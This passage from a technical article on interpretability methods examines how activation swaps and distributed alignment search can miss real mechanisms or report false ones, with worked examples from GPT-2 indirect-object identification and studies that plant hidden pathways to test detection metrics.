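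Quirke checked in two ways that the general approach can detect a transferable state. First, adding a task direction worked in prompts that left the task unspecified, so nothing competed with it. Second, to test a case with competition, Quirke trained three small transformers to add or subtract. One formed a compact state that could override the operation in the prompt, and the intervention detected it. Neither check used the attention heads of a large model in prompts that already requested another operation, so the sensitivity of the main test is still uncertain.

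## Indirect objects in GPT-2: how swaps miss real use and report false use

Quirke's swaps of attention heads did not establish whether the heads lacked a transferable operation or the test was too insensitive to detect one. Positive results can also mislead, because a swap can change an answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. Researchers have studied both errors in a task that GPT-2 Small performs by a fairly well understood mechanism.

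### Finding the other name

GPT-2 Small continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, since the model has to name the person who receives the drink. Kevin Wang and colleagues analysed it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and proposed an algorithm that the model follows. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) summarises the algorithm as finding the two names, detecting which one occurs again, and predicting the other.

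Two groups of attention heads matter most here. The four S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8 (numbered from 0), write a signal at the last token that marks the subject (the "S"), here John, as the name for later heads to avoid. The name mover heads, in layers 9 to 11, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the last token, where the model predicts it.

The signal could mean "avoid John" or "avoid the second name". In the sentence above, both give the answer "Mary". An experimenter can tell these apart by changing the names and their positions independently. The table shows the answer each kind of signal should produce when we swap the S-inhibition heads' outputs into this sentence from three different sources.

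| Source sentence | Signal about position | Signal about the name |
|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary went …, John gave … | John | Mary |
| When John and Mary went …, Mary gave … | Mary | John |
| When Mary and John went …, Mary gave … | John | John |

In the first source, John is still the repeated name but now comes first, so a position signal would make the name movers attend less to Mary. The third source changes both the repeated name and its position, so it can't distinguish the two signals. Wang and colleagues found that the signal is mainly about position.

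### Use that a swap can miss

A model may use a component even when swapping its activations has only a small effect, because other components may take over. For example, GPT-2 Small has backup name mover heads, which do similar work to the name movers and become more active when those are removed.

Deleting the name movers can make their contribution look too small, because backup heads compensate for the loss. Researchers usually measure the model's preference for the right name by its logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". This is the logarithm of the odds between the two names, and GPT-2's average is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the name movers contribute 3.0 of this. If an experimenter deletes them and the backup heads then add 2.6, the preference only falls to 3.1, and the name movers seem to contribute 0.4. If the experimenter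 instead holds the backup heads at their original outputs during the deletion, the preference falls to 0.5, a drop equal to the name movers' full contribution of 3.0.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) by McGrath and colleagues, which Makelov and colleagues cite, later showed that this kind of self-repair can cause false negatives when researchers intervene on whole components of large language models. When an earlier component is removed, later ones that are usually dormant become active. Swapping a signal before it reaches either the main or the backup heads reduces this problem, because both then receive the source's version.

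Information can also be spread over components that have little effect individually. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used DAS to look for a direction carrying the position signal in each attention head of layer 8. No swap in a single head succeeded, but swaps along a direction in the layer's combined attention output succeeded about 48 per cent of the time. Heads 6 and 10, the two that mattered most, reached less than 20 per cent together. These figures count only changed answers, so they don't show whether a single head shifted the scores without changing the answer.

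A copy at another position can have the same effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives the example of a base film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source review is negative, with other words in place of "sweet" and "cherished". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the state at either word at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as swapping every position in the layer, because later layers still read the original sentiment from the other word. An experimenter who recorded only the final answer might see no effect from either swap, as happened with the stories about what a character could see.

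A swap also has no effect if the relevant value is the same in base and source. In "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", the repeated name comes second, as it does in the sentence about Mary and John. Swapping a perfect representation of position between them would leave the answer as "Mary". Like the MoNLI sentences that share a word relation, such pairs are useful only as controls.

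### A change that neither state could cause

Makelov and colleagues describe how a subspace swap can produce the opposite error, making it look as if a model uses information that it doesn't use. They illustrate this with a state of two numbers. Suppose the base state is (−1, 0), the source state is (1, 0), and the output is the second number. The inputs differ only in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, so the output is 0 for both.

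Suppose we now swap along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The difference between source and base is (2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to the base gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1, although it is 0 for both original states.

| What the swap replaces | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| the whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
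| the first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| the second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| the part along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| the part along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

Makelov and colleagues call a direction disconnected if changing the state along it never affects the output. A direction is dormant if swapping values that occur on ordinary inputs has almost no effect, but some other value would change the output substantially. In the example, the first axis is disconnected and the second is dormant. The diagonal combines them, so swapping along it turns a difference on the disconnected axis into a change on the dormant one.

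If the direction makes an angle α with the disconnected axis, the swap changes the output by 2 sin α cos α. The change is zero along either axis and largest at 45 degrees, so a method that searches for the direction with the largest effect will choose an equal mixture of the two axes. DAS searches this way when its training rewards only the change in the answer.

### The same effect in GPT-2

The MLP layers of a transformer contain many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 hidden activations, and a matrix then maps these back to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer therefore have no effect on the MLP's output. The layer-8 MLP is a natural place to look for the problem because it lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, where it can receive the position signal, but Wang and colleagues found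 no significant contribution from it.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. Each test pair had the same names in opposite orders, so transferring the position should make the wrong name more likely. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that had not appeared in training. The main measure was

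share of the preference removed = 1 − (logit difference after the swap) / (logit difference before it)

At 100 per cent, the model gives both names the same probability, and above that it gives the wrong name a higher probability. The table gives averages in per cent.

| What the swap replaced | Preference removed | Wrong name became the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: all hidden activations | −8 | 0.0 |
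| MLP: learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP: connected part of that direction | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| MLP: disconnected part of that direction | 0 | 0.0 |
| residual stream: whole state | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| residual stream: learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| residual stream: connected part of that direction | 127.5 | 63.1 |

In the MLP, swapping along the learned direction removed nearly half of the preference, but swapping all the hidden activations slightly strengthened it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of its effect, even though swapping that part alone does nothing. The diagonal in the two-number example behaves the same way. The MLP's output originally depended only weakly on the order of the names, but swapping along the learned direction reversed that dependence and made it strong.

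A larger subspace did not solve the problem. Swapping along 100 learned directions in the MLP removed 62 per cent of the preference, but this fell to 17 per cent when the swap no longer mixed the disconnected parts with the connected ones. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This had an even larger effect than the direction in the real MLP, so the effect can't depend on anything the real MLP had learned about names.

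The direction in the residual stream did much better on this test. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so "connected" here means the part that three name mover heads can read. Keeping only that part hardly reduced the effect of the swap. The learned direction was also similar to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Their cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with 1 for identical directions and about 0.03 for random ones. Only the S-inhibition heads made a contribution along the learned direction that depended on the order of the names. The position signal therefore comes from the S-inhibition heads and goes to the name mover heads, which a successful swap alone would not have shown.

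### Facts and edits in GPT2-XL

Makelov and colleagues repeated the test with facts in the larger GPT2-XL. The base might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the source "The Colosseum is in". For each of 40 such pairs, covering eight kinds of relation, they learned a separate direction in MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Swapping along these directions often changed the answer, such as from "Paris" to "Rome". Swapping only the connected part, or all of the MLP's hidden activations, had a negligible effect.

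This result also matters for methods that edit facts. ROME (Meng and colleagues, 2022) changes a fact by adding a simple matrix to an MLP's output weights. Hase and colleagues later found that such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL by changing activations along a single direction. The approximation lost almost all of its effect when they removed the direction's disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction, so its success doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact.

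Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common. If one component sends a signal to another through the residual stream, each MLP between them is likely to contain one direction that varies with the signal and another that can influence the later component, even if the MLP plays no part in the task. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and checking the result with evidence other than its effect on the model's answer.

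### The reply

Wu and colleagues, whose group had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these cases reveal facts about distributed representations that methods such as DAS ought to discover. They agree that such cases will be common in MLPs.

Their main argument uses a small network that Makelov and colleagues introduced as an illustration. For an input x, its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected, because the third number carries the input to the output. But swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5. Makelov and colleagues call this direction illusory.

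Wu and colleagues apply the test for disconnected parts to the direction that everyone accepts, (0, 0, 1). This direction splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap using only the connected part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

They attribute this to geometry. Real inputs usually produce states in only a small part of activation space, and the differences between those states can lie partly along disconnected directions. A faithful representation can therefore have a large disconnected part too. They also say the small network has two valid explanations, just as x − x + x can be read as copying x through either positive term.

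The rest of the reply concerns the experiments:

- In the MLP, the learned direction changed the answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find any relevant structure, since they had reached about 85 per cent in a reasoning task with another model.
- The share of the preference removed can be large when little has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the share is about 50 per cent.
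- Makelov and colleagues had compared how widely activations vary along the connected and disconnected parts. Such comparisons are correlational, and they cannot establish which part causes an effect.
- In the test with facts, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair. It could therefore learn to return that source's answer without representing anything general about locations.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the experiment on names. Accuracy was about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4 per cent in the MLP's hidden activations, close to the original results.

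### Which points survive

The calculation with the small network is weaker than it looks because it uses a connected part of length 0.45, whereas the swap formula assumes a direction of length one. Rescaling the part to length one removes the discrepancy. The swap then gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8), whose output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the correct direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does this rescaling, but they say it would make the discrepancy larger.

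However, the illusory direction also passes the test. The small network has only one connected direction, so the connected parts of both directions become identical after rescaling. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP has up to 768 connected directions. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction between the directions is artificial in the small network, because rotating its coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the ordinary one.

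The comparison with the full MLP swap does not depend on this test. Transferring one part of the source's hidden activations moved the answer towards the wrong name, but transferring all of them did not. So the learned direction's success does not show that this MLP uses the order of the names.

The MLP may still contain two meaningful parts whose effects cancel, like the two diagonals in the table. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that it is implausible, partly because random weights produced the same effect and partly because every MLP along the route would need such a pair. A swap can also leave the range of natural states without being illusory. The accepted swap in the small network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces.

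The criticism of the test with facts is sound, but it also supports the warning that a successful learned swap may reveal little about where the information is.

Which measure to use depends on what one wants to learn. A researcher who requires the answer to change would rightly dismiss a success rate of 4.2 per cent. But GPT-2 strongly prefers the right name to begin with, so a swap can have a non-negligible effect without changing the answer. Removing 46.7 per cent of an average logit difference of 3.5 lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. Several components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

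### Why a part can do more than the whole

In Makelov and colleagues' table, swapping even the well-supported direction in the residual stream had a larger effect (140.7 per cent) than swapping the whole state that contains it (123.6 per cent). Tanyel and Ayvaz investigated when this happens and how much of it depends on the training objective.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient, which records how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. For small differences, the effect of swapping along a direction d of length one is approximately

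effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

where the dot means multiplying the coordinates in pairs and adding the results. If we divide the space into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of swapping the whole state. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. In the table of two-number states, the diagonals have effects of 1 and −1, which add up to the whole-state effect of 0.

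The same thing can happen when the network does use the information. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does swapping along (1, 0), the direction in which the inputs differ. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and swapping perpendicular to that direction has an effect of −0.207. The larger effect doesn't make the halfway direction a better representation of the variable.

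If the gradients of all pairs point in the same direction, the largest possible effect depends only on the angle θ between that direction and the average difference between the states:

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

At an angle of 0, the ratio is 1, so no direction has a larger effect than the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, the best direction would have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

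The usual DAS loss, which RAVEL also uses, favors directions that push the model beyond its normal response. If the model gives "Japan" a probability of 0.9 on the source prompt, a direction whose swap produces 0.99 gets a lower loss than one whose swap produces 0.9.

### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks. They first made the swaps at the last token's state after the final layer, where swapping the whole state has exactly the effect of replacing the input. DAS with the usual loss exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations. Each model's median DAS effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. When they trained from the same starting directions with a loss that penalised any departure from the effect of replacing the input, the results were typically within 3 per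 cent of that effect.

Inside the network, swapping the whole state at one position may produce only part of the total effect, so they measured the swap's effect separately at each site. In six small models, DAS swaps had a significantly larger effect than whole-state swaps at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The table gives examples from Qwen2.5-0.5B on the film review, where 1 is the effect of replacing the whole input. The whole-state column is generous because it also counts what the site adds when swapped together with one other part of the sentence.

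| Site | Whole state | DAS | DAS with attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| last token, after the final layer | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The swap at "cherished" worked mainly by changing how later positions distributed their attention. Holding all later attention weights at their base values removed 89 per cent of the effect. Across all the sites, this removed 58 per cent of the excess over the whole-state effect, but only about 10 per cent of the whole-state effect itself. Swapping along a learned direction can therefore make the model read from a position that otherwise gets little attention. After the final layer, no attention remains to be changed, so the excess comes from the geometry alone.

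At 4,300 sites, swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, even by the generous reference, but the DAS swap did. A researcher who used DAS to map the network's route from the input to the answer would wrongly include these sites. Most of the false effects were small, with a median of 0.04, but about one in ten was 0.43 or more.

Inside the network, training a direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input still produced an excess effect. Training it to match the effect of swapping the whole state at the same site removed most of that excess. We would roughly expect this, since the loss then directly rewards matching that effect, and a direction can have the right effect size without representing the right variable. But the result shows that the size of the effect depends heavily on the training target the researcher chooses.

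### What this changes in published comparisons

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, ranks methods by how strongly their swaps change the output. In its published results, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code mistakenly exchanged the token positions for base and source in 19 of the tasks. On the other ten, DAS scored higher than the whole-state swap in all 90 published results, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute DAS's lead to larger effects and find no sign that it located the information more precisely. The benchmark also measures selectivity using a control task, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes. On that measure, DAS was no better than the whole-state swap on the typical task in seven of the nine model sizes.

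The problem remains when swaps are scored by accuracy, which counts changed answers. At 8,800 of the 16,489 sites with an excess, DAS also had significantly higher accuracy than the whole-state swap. When both methods change every answer, accuracy can't show which one moved the output too far.

Some published results are less clear. A learned direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b had a reported score of 109.8 per cent, on a scale where swapping the whole state at the same positions gives 100. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they obtained 114.7 per cent, but the interval ran from 85.0 to 137.4, so their result doesn't establish a score above 100.

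They recommend reporting the whole-state effect next to every learned effect, along with the result when attention is held fixed. The comparison measures only effect size, so it can't identify a false direction by itself. The illusory direction in the small network has exactly the same effect as the whole state, and the well-supported direction for name position in GPT-2 has a larger one.

The whole-state effect can be too low for the same reasons that any swap can miss real use. At "sweet", it was only half the total effect because "cherished" still carried the base's sentiment. The generous reference accounts for information in one other part of the sentence, but not for information spread over three or more. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore do not count a learned effect below the reference against a method. If there is a learned effect at a site where the whole state seems to have none, the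 reference may also be too low, although they consider a hidden signal unlikely at most of these sites.

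## Planted pathways: right answers produced by the wrong mechanism

The dormant directions in GPT-2 Small show that a subspace swap can change an answer through computation the model does not normally perform. Researchers could recognise this because they already understood much of how the model finds the other name. They lack that knowledge for most networks, so they need another way to tell whether a successful swap worked through the model's own mechanism. They can check whether the swapped state resembles a natural one. They can also deliberately add a false mechanism to a network, so that they know which swaps depend on it.

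### States that no input produces

Combining parts of two natural states can give an off-distribution state even when each part is ordinary. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose that a state consists of two numbers and that every natural state lies at distance r from zero. If the base is (0, r) and the source is (r, 0), swapping the first number gives (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

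√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 1.41r, so no input produces it. Swapping both numbers would give (r, 0), which is back on the circle.

The problem also arises with shapes other than circles. Grant and colleagues consider natural states that fill a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. They prove that swapping coordinates between states always produces a state inside the region only if the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Correlated coordinates don't fill such a box, so some swaps must produce states outside the region.

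They then looked for this divergence in Llama-based language models, using three ways of editing states. The first was Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of tags, which adds an average difference to a state. The second replaced states with their reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder, and the third was a version of DAS on a task about prices. They compared the edited states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far, on average, the states in one set would have to move to match the other set. All three methods produced a larger distance than the baseline for natural states. Grant and colleagues show the distances only in a graph, and they stress that divergence alone does not make a method's conclusions wrong.

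### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers' output, as when it lies along a disconnected direction. It can also be harmless when it changes a number that the later layers use. Suppose they use only the sign of x₂, and the natural states include (1, 2) and (5, 10). Replacing the second number of (5, 10) with that of (1, 2) gives (5, 2). No input produces this combination, but x₂ is still positive, so the output stays the same.

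Grant and colleagues call divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. They construct a small network with three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' total is above zero. The third unit computes

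max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

Each class has two natural states. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the states of class B.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
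| first B state after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second B state after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now assigns both edited states to class A, as the experimenter hoped, but it does so for the first through unit 3, which no natural state activates. To confirm this, Grant and colleagues move that edited state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, where the total falls to zero. This check is less convincing than it looks, because that point is the average of the two natural A states, and the network doesn't assign even that average to class A.

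A hidden pathway can also open without any single number leaving its normal range. In another of their examples, the output is

y = x₁ − x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₄

and the first two numbers are equal in every natural state, so they cancel. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Swapping only x₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y = −1. The swap has produced exactly the source's output by changing a number that normally makes no difference. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

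Some effects appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network with three units, the edited state leads to class A when a separate context value is below 0.75 and to a third class, C, when it is above 0.75. Without the edit, no context value below 1 would lead to C. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this effect.

How much this matters depends on the claim. In a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues distinguished between claiming to have found "a" pathway that does something and claiming to have found "the" pathway. The edit to the first B state supports the weaker claim, since unit 3 can turn a B into an A, but it doesn't show how the network normally recognises an A.

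### Training a swap to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by adding a penalty to the training of DAS. The penalty compares each swapped state h′ with a target, h_CL, which is the average of natural states that already have the values the swap should produce. If a swap should yield France with the second tag, for example, the target would be the average state for France in prompts where it belongs to the second pair. The penalty is

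L_CL = ½ ‖h′ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h′, h_CL)

where the first term measures the distance between the two states and the second rewards them for pointing in the same direction. The full training loss is ε · L_CL + L_DAS, and the experimenter chooses ε.

On the price task, small values of ε reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues then used artificial states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. They trained one set of directions with the ordinary DAS loss and another with only a version of the penalty that applies to the meaningful directions. The divergence along the meaningful dimensions was 0.032 with the ordinary loss and 0.007 with the penalty, and IIA was above 99 per cent for both.

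The penalty also helped when Grant and colleagues trained the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training explained 73 per cent of the variance in this transfer accuracy. That is a correlation in a small artificial task, and the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence. The researchers say that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for distinguishing harmful divergence from harmless.

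### Adding a pathway with a known effect

Such a method is hard to test, because in an ordinary network nobody knows which successful swaps used a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) got around this by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and Chen used a subject–verb agreement task, in which the model continues text such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and a gender task, in which it continues text such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The base and source texts differ only in the number or gender of the subject, and they kept only pairs that the model answered correctly by a clear margin. They intervened on the residual stream at the subject or the last token.

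Each planted unit sits in a later layer and reads the last token's state x along a direction u. Its activation is

a = max(0, u · x − b)

The threshold b is the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt, plus a small margin. If the largest value is 4 and the margin is 0.3, the unit stays at zero until u · x exceeds 4.3. The unit is therefore inactive on every benchmark prompt and doesn't change the model's answers to them. An intervention that raises u · x to 5 activates it.

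Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time. Half read directions along which natural states vary a lot, so an intervention can reach them by pushing too far in an ordinary direction. The other half read directions along which natural states hardly vary. The four families of pathway differ in what the units act on.

| Family | What the planted units act on | What is unusual when they are active |
|---|---|---|
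| silent | the scores of the output tokens | new units that are normally at zero |
| hijack | one existing MLP neuron | that neuron leaves its normal range |
| distributed | 64 existing neurons | some of these neurons leave their range |
| in-range | 128 existing neurons, each held within its range | only the combination of values |

Switching the planted units off shows whether an intervention depended on them. Suppose an intervention moves the logit difference to 2 in favour of "she", the intended answer. If the difference is −1 with the units off, the intervention was a wrong-mechanism success, because the model would have answered "he" without them. Liu and Chen also use a weaker label, "pathway-dominated", for interventions in which the units supply more than half of the final difference. For example, an intervention gets this label if switching the units off lowers the difference from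 3 to 1, even though the answer is still right.

In all, they ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of model, task, site, pathway and random seed. These included whole-state swaps, DAS and deliberately exaggerated edits, such as adding up to five times the average difference between two classes.

### Why distance from natural states is a poor guide

The obvious way to catch a wrong-mechanism success is to measure how far the new state lies from natural ones at the site of the intervention. Liu and Chen tested several such measures, including the distance to the nearest natural state and local-PCA distance, which is the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural states. They evaluated each measure by its AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better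 than guessing.

On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing for every model and pathway family. The wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger one. Treating small distances as suspicious wouldn't solve the problem, because for subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models the scores were near 0.5, about the same as guessing.

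A researcher who has just changed an answer as predicted needs to know whether that success is genuine, and the distances fail to show this. They look more useful when failed interventions are included, scoring between 0.53 and 0.84 at picking out pathway-dominated interventions from the full set.

Researchers often check the state at the site of the swap. Kumaran and colleagues reported that the edited states in their confidence experiments had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and lengths within about 10 per cent of theirs. These figures can't exclude a hidden pathway. They also argue that swaps at the next token disturbed the state about as much but didn't produce the same effect. This is good evidence that general disturbance didn't cause the effect, but there could still be a hidden pathway that can be reached only from the line break.

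The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags an edited state as harmful if it is statistically far from natural states and has a sizeable effect on the output. Distances adjusted for natural variation, like this one, gave inconsistent results in Liu and Chen's tests, with scores from 0.28 to 0.82. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) instead trains a model of natural activations and uses it to pull edited states back towards them. This should help with states that are clearly damaged, but a state can look natural where it was edited and still activate a pathway later in the model.

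We also can't tell from the size of the edit whether it opened a hidden pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a swap along one learned direction never changes the state by more than a whole-state swap does, so it can open such a pathway without an unusually large change.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's alternative, hidden-pathway contribution (HPC), is based on what happens after the intervention and doesn't require knowing where a pathway is.

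1. Run the model on natural prompts, and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1 per cent of values at either end.
2. Intervene, and note the model's answer and the logit difference, LD.
3. Repeat the intervention while holding every later neuron within its range for that answer, and record the new difference, LD_clamped.
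4. Calculate how much of the support for the answer has disappeared.

The formula is

HPC = max(0, s · (LD − LD_clamped)) / M

where s is 1 or −1, according to which answer LD favours, and M is the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts. Suppose M is 4 and the intervention gives a difference of 5. If clamping lowers it to −1, HPC is 6/4 = 1.5, so the answer depended heavily on unusual activity. If clamping lowers it only to 4.8, HPC is 0.05. Harmless divergence that the later layers ignore gives an HPC of zero.

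The table shows AUROC scores for finding wrong-mechanism successes on the gender task. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed families, whose activity shows up in single neurons. The last column gives scores for a variant that first moves each later activation onto a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural activations with the same answer.

| Model | Pathways | Nearest natural state | HPC | HPC with projection |
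|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | visible | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.82–0.86 |
| GPT-2 Small | in-range | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | visible | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | in-range | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | visible | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Pythia-6.9B | in-range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | visible | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.88–0.93 |
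| Qwen2.5-7B | in-range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Across both tasks, HPC scored 0.82 to 1.00 on visible pathways. These scores partly reflect the benchmark's design, since HPC tests for the kind of activity that Liu and Chen planted. For the silent family, the test is almost circular. A silent unit's natural range is only zero, so clamping switches it off, and Liu and Chen also switched units off to decide which successes were false. For this reason, they present the visible families as a sanity check.

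The in-range family is the harder test, and ordinary HPC did much worse on it, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 over the two tasks in the three larger models. The example with cancelling numbers shows why. Every number in (1, 3, 1, 1) is within its natural range, so clamping doesn't change the state. Projection could help, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal in natural states. Moving the state to the nearest point where they are equal gives (2, 2, 1, 1), and the output returns to 1.

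In the real models, projection raised the in-range scores to 0.73–0.85 for Pythia and to 0.85 for subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen score comes from only six of 24 configurations, because the others had too few wrong-mechanism successes. Projection didn't help enough on the gender task in GPT-2 or Qwen2.5-7B.

Scores for single configurations are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the HPC score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Averages over many configurations are more reliable, and HPC scored well above local-PCA distance on visible pathways for every random seed they compared.

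### DAS and the planted shortcut

The ordinary DAS loss doesn't penalise using a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained visible pathways. The table gives the percentage of DAS's successes that were pathway-dominated.

| Model | Gender | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95 | 0.2–7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 |
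| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 |

On the gender task, between 81 and 100 per cent of the successes therefore owed most of their margin to planted units. DAS used in-range pathways less often, in 6 to 25 per cent of its successes. It seems to use whichever pathway is easier. GPT-2 relied on planted units much less for subject–verb agreement, where Liu and Chen say the natural signal is strong.

They also ran a version of DAS that could not use the 32 directions of greatest natural variation at the site or the direction DAS had learned in the unmodified model. If those directions contain the genuine signal, this version should fail. With visible pathways, it still succeeded in 8 to 26 per cent of gender cases, and planted pathways dominated 76 to 100 per cent of these successes.

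Liu and Chen then added a penalty for unnatural activity in GPT-2's later layers, whereas Grant and colleagues had penalised divergence at the swapped state itself. For the visible pathways on the gender task, the penalty reduced the share of unrestricted DAS successes that the planted pathway dominated from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent, so DAS could usually find a route through the model's own computation once the shortcut was penalised. Restricted DAS succeeded less often with the penalty, and planted pathways still dominated at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes.

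### Networks without planted pathways

Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the unmodified models, and for every model except Pythia-1.4B they included the task of finding the other name. They counted a success as suspect if its HPC exceeded 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For whole-state swaps, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes were suspect for any combination of model and task.

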